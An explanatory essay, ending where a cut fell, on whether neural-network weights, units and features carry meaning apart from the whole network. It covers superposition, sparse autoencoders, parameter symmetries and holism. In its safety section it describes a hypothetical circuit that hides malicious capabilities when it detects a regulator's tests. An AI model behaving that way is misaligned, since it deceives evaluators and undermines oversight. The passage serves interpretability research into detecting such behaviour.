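# Does a neural network's weight or unit have a meaning of its own? Context and the interpretation of single components

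## What is being asked: components, meaning and two kinds of context

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets these weights by starting from random values and adjusting them repeatedly until the network performs well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Large language models have billions of weights. Engineers can look up any one of them, but they cannot infer anything from its value, say 0.0173, about what the model has learned or what it will do next.

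Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained network produces its behaviour. Researchers usually split a network into components and explain these one at a time. A component can be any part that someone proposes to interpret alone: a single weight, a neuron, a larger block such as an attention head, or a pattern running across many neurons. This approach assumes, perhaps falsely, that a component has a meaning of its own, so that a researcher could correctly say "this one stands for the colour blue" without describing the rest of the network. No single bit of a compressed photograph stands for the sky, though the whole file encodes one. Components of a neural network might likewise have a role in the whole but no meaning apart from it.

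### A network small enough to write out

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. It has two hidden units (units are also known as neurons) and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The weights are the multipliers. Four of them, all equal to 1, connect the inputs to the hidden units, and two more, 1 and −2, connect the hidden units to the output. The −1 inside the second unit is a bias, a constant that training also sets. The function max(0, ·) turns negative sums into zero, and without a nonlinear function like this the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula. The values that the units take on a particular input are their activations, which change with every input while the weights stay fixed as the network runs.

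| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. The first unit counts the inputs that are on, and the second is active only when both inputs are on.

The activations of the layer's two hidden units form a vector, which is a point in a plane. Describing that point requires a choice of axes, called a basis. The units supply one basis. Another has the coordinates $a = h_1 - h_2$ and $b = h_2$. Over the four rows of the table, $a$ takes the values 0, 1, 1, 1 and $b$ takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1, so $a$ means "at least one input is on" and $b$ means "both are on". The output is now $a - b$. The network computes exactly what it did before, but the layer no longer seems to contain a count, and the weight on "both are on" has changed from −2 to −1.

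Anyone who wants to say what a weight means must first say what it connects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah compared weights to the instructions of a computer program and activations to its variables. The instruction y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Olah added that x and y in turn get their meaning from how the program uses them.

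### Features, superposition and two tools

If the units are the wrong axes, other directions may be the right ones. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations proposed as one unit of representation. Most researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include this in their definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They say that a feature belongs to a concept, and that its activation must both predict that concept and affect the related behaviour. Part of the dispute is whether the directions researchers find meet this definition. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compares one set of candidate units with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts broke concepts down into primitives. A small subset of the units matched a whole primitive, but more often a primitive was spread over several units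 in different layers.

Researchers became interested in directions because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as cars and cats. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer of two units can store three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other arrows gives −0.5 where it should give 0. This overlap, called interference, does little harm if few features are active at once. A layer with thousands of dimensions can also fit a great many arrows at nearly right angles, which keeps the interference between any two of them small. Interference also affects the connections between features, some of which, called interference weights, serve no useful function.

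A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, though. In the toy network, the first unit equals $a + b$, a mixture of "at least one" and "both", even though two units are enough to give each feature its own unit. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result by Lecomte and colleagues, that neurons can become polysemantic even when the features do not outnumber them.

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains that training keeps the sum short by penalizing the total activity of the autoencoder's hidden units, of which there may be tens of thousands or even millions. He gives an example from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, picked because it was unusually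 clean, in which Ishmael finds himself "growing grim". On the word "growing", only four features in one small model's dictionary were noticeably active. The strongest responds to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", a third to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and the last, as Grindrod reads it, to verbs that go with body parts.

A transcoder is closely related to an autoencoder, but it learns to produce a layer's output from its input, again through a few active features. It therefore imitates the layer's computation, while an autoencoder only copies the layer's activations. Grindrod notes that if a layer deals mostly with word endings, a transcoder's features will tend to as well, while an autoencoder must account for everything in the activations.

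### The residual stream

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. An attention module, made up of several heads working in parallel, brings in information from other tokens. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately, and in its simplest form it is a larger version of the toy network's hidden layer. Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

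$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are what the attention module and the MLP of each layer have added. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can pick out what a single head contributed. But that contribution goes into a vector that any later layer can read, and its effect depends on those layers.

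The residual stream also lacks natural axes. In an MLP's hidden layer, the bending function acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to treat the neurons as the right axes. Axes singled out in this way are called a privileged basis. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, so a feature there may point in any direction.

### Two kinds of context

The claim that a component's meaning depends on context can refer to two kinds of context. The network context is the other weights of the same trained network, which stay fixed while the network runs. The input context is the text or image the network is processing, which changes from run to run.

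The toy network shows both kinds of dependence on context. If the last weight changes from −2 to −1 and the second hidden unit stays as it is, the output column becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, so the network now detects whether at least one input is on. The second unit still becomes active on the same input as before, but it used to reduce the count from two to zero and now reduces it only to one. Its role depends on network context because it changed when a weight elsewhere changed. The effect of the weight from $x_1$ to the second unit depends on input context. In the original network, switching $x_1$ on raises that unit from 0 to 1 when $x_2$ is 1 but leaves it unchanged when $x_2$ is 0.

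People often defend a claim about one kind of context with evidence about the other. A researcher who shows that a feature responds to the same subject in ten thousand documents has good evidence that it is stable across inputs. But all those readings come from one set of weights, so they don't show what the feature would do with different weights. A critic who shows that altering later layers would change a feature's effect has shown that the effect depends on the rest of the network, but the feature may still do the same job on every input this network receives.

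For someone inspecting a single finished model, a component's dependence on the rest of the network is, at least in principle, a milder problem than its dependence on the input. The rest of the network is available to study and stays fixed unless the developer trains the model further, but nobody can check every possible input.

### Three senses of "meaning"

When researchers say what a component means, they may be saying what makes it active, what it causes, or what it represents in the world. The first two can differ in practice. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it moved the model's output towards war. Together, these two observations suggest "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would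 have suggested alone.

They also measured how far the two kinds of description diverge. For thousands of features and neurons, they had a language model write descriptions, some based on the inputs that activated the component and some on the words it promoted. They then tested each description in two ways. In the first test, a model wrote sentences that should activate the component and sentences that should not, and the description passed if the first set produced the higher average activation. In the second, a judge had to recognise, from the description alone, which of three texts the model had produced with that component amplified. The input-based descriptions did better on the first test and worse on the second, often by wide margins. Some components have a clear meaning in one sense and little or none in the other. For example, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in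 Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covers the inputs that activate it.

Representation requires more than carrying information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and the loosest usage they find requires only that an internal state carry information about something. On that usage, a person's heart rate represents excitement, and a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the border of an object and a bit of texture, all at once. The loose usage also can't account for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the visual image will reach left for a cup on the right. It is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents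 where the cup is, yet it carries just as much information about the cup as before.

Two works from 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set three conditions for a state in a neural network to count as a representation. The state must carry information about something, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent that thing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that the content of a state "is and must be a function of its function in the system".

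If Dennett is right, the third sense involves the network context by definition. The other two involve different parts of that context. What activates a component depends on the weights before it, and what it causes depends on the weights after it. Changing the toy network's last weight therefore changed the second unit's effect but not what activated it. The word "feature" obscures some of this. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for the internal part that represents something (which philosophers call the vehicle) and for what is represented (the content). A vehicle can be in one place in the network while its content depends on things far away.

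### Three positions, with some borrowed names

Philosophers of language have long argued over the same question about words, and their terms also apply to a network's components. Atomism is the view that each word's meaning is independent of every other word's. Molecularism is the view that a word's meaning depends on a comparatively small set of other words. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Ned Block gives the example of "chase", which a molecularist might define as "try to catch". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes holism as the view that the meanings of all the words in a language are interdependent.

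The substitution needs care, because holism could be true of the words a network handles and atomism true of the network's own parts, or the reverse. Grindrod defends a holist picture of how language models capture the meanings of words.

On components, three positions are in play.

- Meaning is use in the whole network, so a component has no meaning that one could state without describing the rest. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* (2023) takes this view of the brain, where neurons acquire meaning through their place in a larger net.
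- Meaning is local once researchers have found the right features. Olah holds out this prospect: with interpretable features at both ends, each weight "can be thought of independently as connecting two features".
- Meaning is local only in newly made parts, which researchers get either by splitting the weight matrices into simpler pieces or by training a different kind of network in which each unit has few connections.

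### What an inspector could hope to find

Much of the interest in the question comes from AI safety. Behavioural tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, but they cannot show that it is unable to, and they may miss an aim that does not appear in the tested outputs. Barez and colleagues list both problems among the cases that require inspecting a model's internals. Researchers hope to look inside a model before release for the concept of a nerve agent, or for a goal its developers did not intend.

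An inspector then has to know which sense of meaning a label relies on. Researchers have found directions in language models that they can use to tell whether a statement is true, and one team titled its paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that carrying such information does not by itself make a state a belief, and that someone must also show that the state drives the model's behaviour in the appropriate way.

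A correct label for what a component does can leave out what an inspector most needs to know. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits (groups of connected components) that all withhold information. The first conceals malicious capabilities when it detects a regulator's tests. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis when a user reports chest pain and sends them to emergency care instead. An inspector who knew only that each circuit suppresses information might delete all three.

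How much a search through the components can establish depends on which of the three positions is true. If meaning is local to the right features, an inspector with a complete dictionary of them could look for dangerous entries, and finding none would be evidence of safety. If a part's meaning depends on its use in the whole network, a dictionary with no dangerous entries is little evidence of safety, because parts with harmless labels could combine into a dangerous plan. A feature labelled "deception" might also only help the model follow the plot of a crime novel. If only newly made parts have local meaning, the inspector must first make them, then show either that they compute what the original model computes or that a network built to be readable can perform the original's tasks.

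## Why a single weight says nothing by itself

The three positions have a common starting point. Whatever their holders think about neurons, features or newly made parts, they agree that an inspector learns nothing from the bare value of one weight. The main ground for this is that anyone can rewrite a trained network with different weights and leave its behaviour exactly as it was. Mathematicians call such a rewriting a parameter symmetry, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the known ones. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases of a network $f$, and $\theta'$ for the changed ones, the strictest kind of symmetry requires that

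$$f(\theta', x) = f(\theta, x) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

including inputs that nobody will ever try.

### Reordering and rescaling units

The simplest symmetry is swapping hidden units. If an engineer reverses the order of the toy network's two hidden units and moves their weights and biases with them, the network computes the same outputs, but the weight from "unit 1" to the output changes from 1 to −2. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. In a network with several hidden layers, these numbers multiply (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026). So a weight's position in a file, such as "third layer, fifth unit", gives no information about what the weight does.

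The size of a weight is no better guide. The function max(0, ·), which engineers call ReLU, has the property that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Take a single unit with an incoming weight of 2, a bias of −4 and an outgoing weight of 3. Multiplying the incoming weight and the bias by ten and dividing the outgoing weight by ten gives

$$3\max(0,\ 2x - 4) = 0.3\max(0,\ 20x - 40).$$

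For $x = 5$ both sides equal 18, and for $x = 1$ both equal 0. The bias has to change along with the weight. If it stayed at −4, the right-hand side would give 28.8 for $x = 5$. The factor of ten was arbitrary, so the incoming weight of 2 could have been any positive number.

The rescaling factor must be positive, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently, so rescaling a ReLU network does not change the sign of a weight. In networks built on tanh, an S-shaped function with $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, even the sign is not fixed. Flipping the signs of all a unit's incoming and outgoing weights does not change what the network computes, so the 2 and 3 could as well be −2 and −3.

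Some changes to an attention head's weights also leave its output the same. The head computes how strongly one token draws on another by multiplying a "query" by a "key". Each is computed with its own weight matrix, and only the product of the two matrices affects the result. If the matrices were single numbers, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 0.5 would give the same result as 0.4 and 5, because both pairs multiply to 2.

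Rescaling a model's weights can mislead people who use them to measure the importance of components, even when the model's predictions stay the same. A common measure uses the gradient, which is how steeply the model's error changes when its weights change slightly. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled the queries and keys of trained models, checked that every prediction stayed the same, and ranked the attention heads by gradient before and after. In 66 comparisons on text classifiers, the two lists of the top three heads typically had one head in common. In the most striking case, Kim used each ranking to choose 22 heads to remove from a classifier of positive and negative sentences. The two selections differed in only four heads, but one pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is about chance. Kim also proved that rescaling can produce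 any ranking of the heads, as long as the gradients are not zero. The eight public models in the study were close to balanced as released, so engineers who don't rescale the weights will rarely meet the extreme cases. However, standard methods of compressing a model rescale its weights deliberately. When Kim instead switched heads off and measured the effect on the output, both versions of a model led to the same choice of heads.

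### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream, the running vector that a transformer keeps for each token, allows a more thorough rewriting. In a stream with only two coordinates, suppose one component writes the vector (5, 0) and a later unit reads it with the weights (2, 1), which gives 5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 10. Rotating both vectors by the same angle, about 53 degrees, changes the written vector to (3, 4) and the reading weights to (0.4, 2.2), but the reading is still 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 2.2 = 10. All four numbers are different, and what the component wrote is now spread across both coordinates instead of being entirely in the first.

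Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that this works for an entire transformer if every matrix that touches the stream turns together. Let $Q$ be the rotation and $Q^\top$ the rotation back. The new matrices are

$$\tilde W_{\text{embd}} = W_{\text{embd}}\,Q, \quad \tilde W_{\text{in}} = Q^\top W_{\text{in}}, \quad \tilde W_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}}\,Q, \quad \tilde W_{\text{head}} = Q^\top W_{\text{head}}.$$

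Here $W_{\text{embd}}$ gives each token its starting vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ stands for the matrices that the attention modules and MLPs use to read the stream, $W_{\text{out}}$ stands for the matrices they use to write to it, and $W_{\text{head}}$ turns the final vector into scores for the next token. Any bias that a module writes into the stream must be rotated too. When a module reads the rotated stream $XQ$, the two rotations cancel: $XQ\,Q^\top W_{\text{in}} = X W_{\text{in}}$. The nonlinear functions inside the module therefore receive the same numbers as before. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that these functions need not have any rotational symmetry themselves, since the rotation is removed before they act and returns only when the module writes its output.

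Normalization layers limit which changes of axes are possible. They sit between the modules and bring each token's vector to a standard size. RMSNorm, which many current language models use, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. That quantity depends only on the vector's length, so rotating the stream leaves it unchanged, but stretching the stream along one axis can change it. Most versions of RMSNorm then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which ties the computation to particular axes. Folding the gains into the matrices that read the stream next removes this dependence, and *QuaRot* (2024) does this too. LayerNorm, an older design, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, allows a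 LayerNorm model only those rotations that keep this direction fixed. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

If the gains stay where they are, much less freedom remains. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) determines exactly how much.

| Normalization layer | Changes of axes that leave the function alone |
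|---|---|
| RMSNorm, gains folded into neighbouring weights | Any rotation or reflection |
| RMSNorm, differing gains left in place | Reordering the coordinates and flipping the sign of any of them |
| LayerNorm, gains folded into neighbouring weights | Rotations that keep the all-equal direction fixed |
| LayerNorm, gains left in place | Reordering the coordinates and flipping all signs at once |

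Even the restricted versions make coordinate numbers meaningless across models. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function. Sweeney applied permitted relabellings to seven models, which changed the output scores by at most about 0.0001, a rounding error. Flipping signs one by one is not permitted in GPT-2 because of its LayerNorm, and doing so changed the scores by more than 100. Sweeney also listed the ten coordinates that most influenced the output in each of four language models. After a permitted relabelling, each new list had no numbers in common with the old one, but all ten matched once Sweeney translated the numbers back.

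The full rotation also works in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a transformer of 200 million weights with a form of RMSNorm with one gain for all coordinates. They then rotated every matrix that reads or writes the residual stream. The model's error on test text rose slightly, by much less than the difference between two training runs started from different random values.

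The same work also reports a finding that limits what the symmetry shows. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. If the axes of the stream were truly arbitrary in trained models, any large feature would lie at a random angle to them and spread over many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalization as the cause and considered rounding unlikely. They mainly suspect Adam, a widely used training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so gives the stored axes a special role. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, contrasts Adam with plain gradient descent. If someone rotates a network's weights, trains it and then undoes the rotation, plain gradient descent yields the same model it would have produced without the rotation, while Adam yields a different one. So a transformer's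 function does not fix its axes, but the axes of an actual model can carry traces of how it was trained. A weight that reads one of the extreme coordinates probably matters more than its neighbours, but finding that out requires looking at the activations in the stream as well as the weight's own value.

### What the rewritings leave alone

In the rescaled unit, 2 × 3 and 20 × 0.3 are both 6. The products of weights along a path survive. A path is a chain of connected units that ends at an output and starts at an input or, as *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) adds, at a bias. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, write a single ReLU unit with incoming weight $v$, bias $w$ and outgoing weight $u$ in terms of these products:

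$$u\max(0,\ vx + w) = \mathbf{1}_{vx+w>0}\,\big(uv\,x + uw\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. In the example, $uv$ is 6 and $uw$ is −12 both before and after the rescaling, so the unit contributes $6x - 12$ when $x$ is above 2 and nothing otherwise. The products leave out only the sign of $u$. Reversing the signs of all three numbers keeps both products the same, but the unit is then on when $x$ is below 2.

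A larger ReLU network works the same way. Each path whose units are all on contributes its product times the input at its start, and the output is the sum of these contributions. In the toy network, each input has a path of value 1 through the first unit and one of value −2 through the second, and the second unit's bias has a path of value (−1) × (−2) = 2. When both inputs are on, the sum is 1 − 2 + 1 − 2 + 2 = 0. When only one is on, the second unit is off, so only that input's path through the first unit remains and the output is 1.

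Rescaling also leaves unchanged the point at which a unit switches on, which is $x = 2$ in both versions. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the nonlinear part of a unit's contribution depends only on the boundary in input space where the unit switches and on its outgoing weights multiplied by the overall size of its incoming weights.

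In a rotated transformer, products of matrices take the place of products of numbers. The effect of one module's output on a later module's input depends on $W_{\text{out}}Q\,Q^\top W_{\text{in}}$, which equals $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ for any rotation $Q$. Researchers try to interpret these products, called virtual weights, in trained language models.

A symmetry by definition leaves the network's function unchanged, so it cannot relabel the inputs or outputs. An input to an image network is the brightness of a particular pixel, and an output of a language model is the score of a particular word. People know what these are before they examine the network, so every complete path through it starts and ends at a known quantity. Researchers have long shown the first-layer weights of image networks as small pictures because those weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values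 of pixels. Rescaling a unit makes its picture fainter or stronger but leaves the pattern the same. A weight in the middle of a network, by contrast, connects two unknown quantities.

A network has far too many paths to be described by its paths alone. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number at around $10^{53}$ for ResNet18, an image network that is small by current standards. An explanation of readable length therefore has to name some of the units between input and output.

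### A program without its variable names

Olah compares this problem to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. Compiling removes the variable names, so a reverse engineer who finds y = x + 5 has to work out what x and y are. If x is a price and y is the price with postage, the 5 is a postage charge. If the program kept all its amounts in cents, it would contain 500 instead of 5 and charge customers the same, just as the rescaled unit contains 20 where the original had 2.

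Olah concludes that we can understand a weight only if we understand the activations it connects. Someone interpreting a network must therefore decide how to divide a layer's activations into parts before naming any of them, just as someone reverse engineering a program must first decide which stretches of memory form one variable. Features are one proposal for such parts.

Olah makes an exception for some simple networks, such as transformers with attention modules and no MLPs. In these, one can multiply out the matrices and describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, without having to name anything in between. In most networks, nonlinear functions prevent this.

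Nobody can test more than a small fraction of a network's possible inputs, but the weights are a finite description of what the network does on all of them. This is why people take on the labour of interpreting them. Reverse engineers have made sense of large compiled programs in the same way, by studying the finite code.

### Labelling both ends of a weight

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, had already turned the idea into a working method on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Its layers apply the same units at every position in an image, so the connection from one unit to another is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. On its own, such a grid is just a pattern of light and dark squares. Voss and colleagues labelled the unit at each end with a feature visualization, an image that a program generates by adjusting pixels until the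 unit responds strongly. They call these images automatic variable names. They also generated one image for each position in the grid, showing what the unit responds to there when all its incoming weights are combined. For a unit that responds to cars, these images showed windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones.

The informative connection is often between units two or more layers apart. To study these connections, the team calculated expanded weights by multiplying the weight matrices between the two layers, either ignoring the nonlinear functions or replacing them with linear ones. For example, one unit takes its strongest inputs from five units that distinguish black-and-white from colour. The combined effect of those five connections is hard to judge by eye, but the expanded weights from the layer before the five units show that the unit detects an absence of colour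 in the centre of its receptive field.

An expanded weight adds up the products of the weights along all the paths between two units, as if every unit on the way were switched on. Rescaling the units in between doesn't change it, but it ignores which of them are actually on. Voss and colleagues found a case where this makes the expanded weight misleading. Some units in InceptionV1 detect a change from fine texture on one side to smooth surface on the other, and others detect the reverse. A boundary detector in the next layer responds to both. Fine texture at a given spot excites one group of these units and inhibits the other, so its effects on the boundary detector cancel in the expanded weight. A texture unit two layers back therefore appears to have no connection with the boundary detector, although it strongly influences the units that the detector relies on.

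A miniature version shows the arithmetic. Let $l$ and $r$ be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, and let

$$a = \max(0,\ l - r), \qquad b = \max(0,\ r - l), \qquad y = a + b.$$

The path from $l$ to $y$ through $a$ has the value 1 and the path through $b$ has the value −1, so the expanded weight from $l$ to $y$ is 0. Yet raising $l$ from 0 to 1 raises $y$ from 0 to 1 when $r$ is 0, and lowers $y$ from 1 to 0 when $r$ is 1. Both effects are as strong as any in the network. The toy network gives the same outputs for inputs of 0 and 1, but its expanded weight from either input is 1 − 2 = −1.

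The fixes that Voss and colleagues suggest all involve looking at how the network behaves on inputs. One can measure the connection on a particular image, factor it over many images into a few main cases, or search for the greatest effect that one unit can have on the other. They also note that a unit has too many connections to show them all. They mostly looked at the largest weights, and did not know how much the many small ones contributed. Rescaling adds to this problem, because a small weight from a unit with large activations can matter as much as a large weight from a unit with small activations. A fair selection would therefore also have to take typical activations into account.

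### From a weight to its neighbours

This refutes atomism about raw weights, the view that a weight's value has a meaning that depends on nothing else in the network. If the value 2 had such a meaning, replacing it with 20 would remove it. Yet an engineer can make this change, compensate for it elsewhere, and leave the network doing exactly what it did before.

Zhao and colleagues collect results showing that a network's function often determines its weights almost completely. In tanh networks that meet certain conditions, reordering units and flipping signs are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. ReLU networks can allow changes beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, a unit that never switches on could have many different biases. But in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, reordering and rescaling are the only such changes unless two units switch at the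 same boundary. If engineers agreed to scale every unit so that its incoming weight vector had length 1, each weight in such a network would have a definite value, up to the order of the units.

The argument also assumes that two networks with the same function have parts with the same meaning, which suits some senses of "meaning" better than others. Theiss and colleagues describe ways to add units to a network without changing its function, such as adding a unit with outgoing weights of 0 or several units whose outputs cancel. With enough such additions, two networks that compute the same function can have almost unrelated patterns of hidden activity. If an added unit responded reliably to cats, it would have a meaning in the sense of what activates it but not in the sense of what it causes, and a test of the network's function alone would miss the first kind of meaning.

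Showing that atomism is false doesn't establish holism. The engineer turned the 2 into 20 by changing only one unit's weights and bias. Someone who knows what the units at both ends of a weight respond to, and how strongly they usually respond, may be able to interpret that weight without knowing anything about the millions of others. Its meaning would then depend on only a few other components, as molecularism holds.

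A holist can answer that a unit's neighbours get their meaning from their own neighbours, and so on through the whole network. Olah accepts something similar for programs, where variables such as x and y ultimately get their meaning from the operations that use them. But researchers don't have to follow this chain to interpret a unit. They can find out that it responds to wheels, for example, by showing the network thousands of images and recording when the unit is active, without reading any of the weights behind it. This works only if the units, or the features that replace them, respond to something people can name.

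Rotation supports holism better than rescaling does. Rotating the axes of the residual stream requires changing every matrix that reads from or writes to it, so what coordinate 17 represents depends on the model as a whole. But a direction that represents plural nouns rotates with the axes, as do the weights that read it. Once researchers have found that direction in a particular model, they need only the direction and a unit's weights to calculate how strongly the unit reads it.

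## The case that a part's meaning is its use in the whole network

Holists argue that units, like weights, can't be interpreted without knowing what they are connected to. What a unit responds to depends on its incoming weights, and interpreting those weights requires understanding the units they come from, which have incoming weights of their own. A unit's effects also depend on the units that receive its output, and on whatever receives theirs.

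This regress ends at pixels or words on one side and at the output scores on the other, but by then the reader has gone through most of the network. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units in each layer, and every unit reads the whole layer before it. A unit in the fifth layer has 1,000 incoming weights. To know what the units behind them respond to, a reader needs another million weights, and each further step back takes a million more. Tracing this one unit back to the input therefore involves 4,001,000 weights, and all but its own 1,000 incoming weights are also needed to explain any other unit in the layer.

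A unit's meaning also depends on other units in its layer, although no path connects them. In the toy network, the natural description of the second unit refers to the first, because the second unit cancels the first unit's count when both inputs are on.

Researchers can avoid the chain by finding experimentally that a unit responds to wheels, but a holist can still call the result incomplete. It describes what activates the unit on the images they happened to use, but not what the rest of the network does with the unit's activity.

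The regress proves that a unit's behaviour depends on a great many weights, but not that stating the unit's role requires describing them. A bank balance depends on every payment into and out of the account, yet a clerk can state the balance without listing the payments. The holist needs a further reason to think that a component's role can't be summarised in the same way.

### From some connections to all

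The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument behind most defences of holism about word meaning. According to this argument, some of the inferences that people draw with a word must be part of its meaning, and if some are, then all are. These inferences also connect words to one another. "Squirrel" leads to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", until each word is tied to all the others.

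Atomists deny the first step of the argument, and molecularists deny the second. When the argument is applied to network components, connections take the place of inferences, and most of the dispute is over the second step. The first is hard to deny, at least for raw weights, because rescaling shows that a weight's value means nothing apart from the values around it.

The molecularist holds that the meaning of "kill" depends on "cause" and "die", but that a person can be wrong about where squirrels live and still know what "squirrel" means. The holist asks what rule separates the inferences that matter to meaning from those that don't. Any such rule seems to need a distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences that are true because of how the world is, and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no clear distinction between them. Jerry Fodor and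 Ernest Lepore concluded that anyone who gives up atomism has no good reason to stop at molecularism instead of going on to holism, and they took this as a reason to stay atomists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have grown more hopeful in recent decades about the distinction Quine rejected, though it remains controversial.

A molecularist, who holds that a part's meaning depends on only some of its connections, has an advantage with networks over words, because engineers can measure how strongly two components are connected. But counting only the strong connections can miss much of a component's role, because many weak connections can together have a larger effect than a strong one. A thousand weights of 0.01, each from a unit with activation 1, add 10 to a unit's input, while a single weight of 5 from such a unit adds only 5. Whether a short list of connections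 captures a component's role therefore depends on how the network distributes its weights and activations. That may differ between components, and we can't determine it in advance by a general argument.

Even if the molecularist could find no rule, holism would not follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that defeating the two rival views shows only that the *determinants* of meaning are interconnected, so that changing one changes the others. Holism is the stronger claim that the meanings themselves change, so a holist must add the premise that every change in the determinants changes the meaning.

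This addition looks doubtful for networks. If an engineer lowers the bias of the toy network's second unit from −1 to −1.1, the unit's activation drops from 1 to 0.9 when both inputs are on and stays at 0 for the other three inputs. A determinant has changed, but "both are on" is as good a label as before. A holist could insist that the meaning has shifted slightly, but then every further step of training would change the meaning of every component at once. This is a form of the common objection that holism makes meanings unstable.

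Another objection concerns how meanings combine. People work out what a new phrase means from the words in it, which suggests that the words have meanings of their own. Fodor and Lepore argued that inferential roles do not combine in this way. From "is a pet fish" one can infer "weighs less than three ounces", but not from "is a pet" or "is a fish" alone. Ned Block answered that the role of "pet" already includes the conditional "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish".

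Parts of a network have conditional roles of this kind. In the toy network, for example, $x_1$ raises the second unit only if $x_2$ is on. Block's answer therefore fits networks well, but a complete statement of a component's role could be very long. If the component's effect could depend on which of 50 others are active, the statement might need a separate clause for each of the $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion.

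Some holists soften their view by appealing to context. Akeel Bilgrami holds that to communicate when one offers the other sugar with coffee, two people need to share only the few beliefs about sugar that matter in that situation. In a roughly similar way, most of a network's features are inactive on any one input, so a component interacts with few others, and an account of what it does on that input can be short. A holist who makes this argument has to accept that the account may be different on the next input.

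### What a dictionary of features would have to be

These arguments apply to any network with many connections. Others challenge the hope that sparse autoencoders will find parts that researchers can interpret separately. The strong feature hypothesis, as its critics call it, is that a network represents everything as directions in its activations, and that each of these directions stands for one thing a person can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough dictionary of features would completely describe the model.

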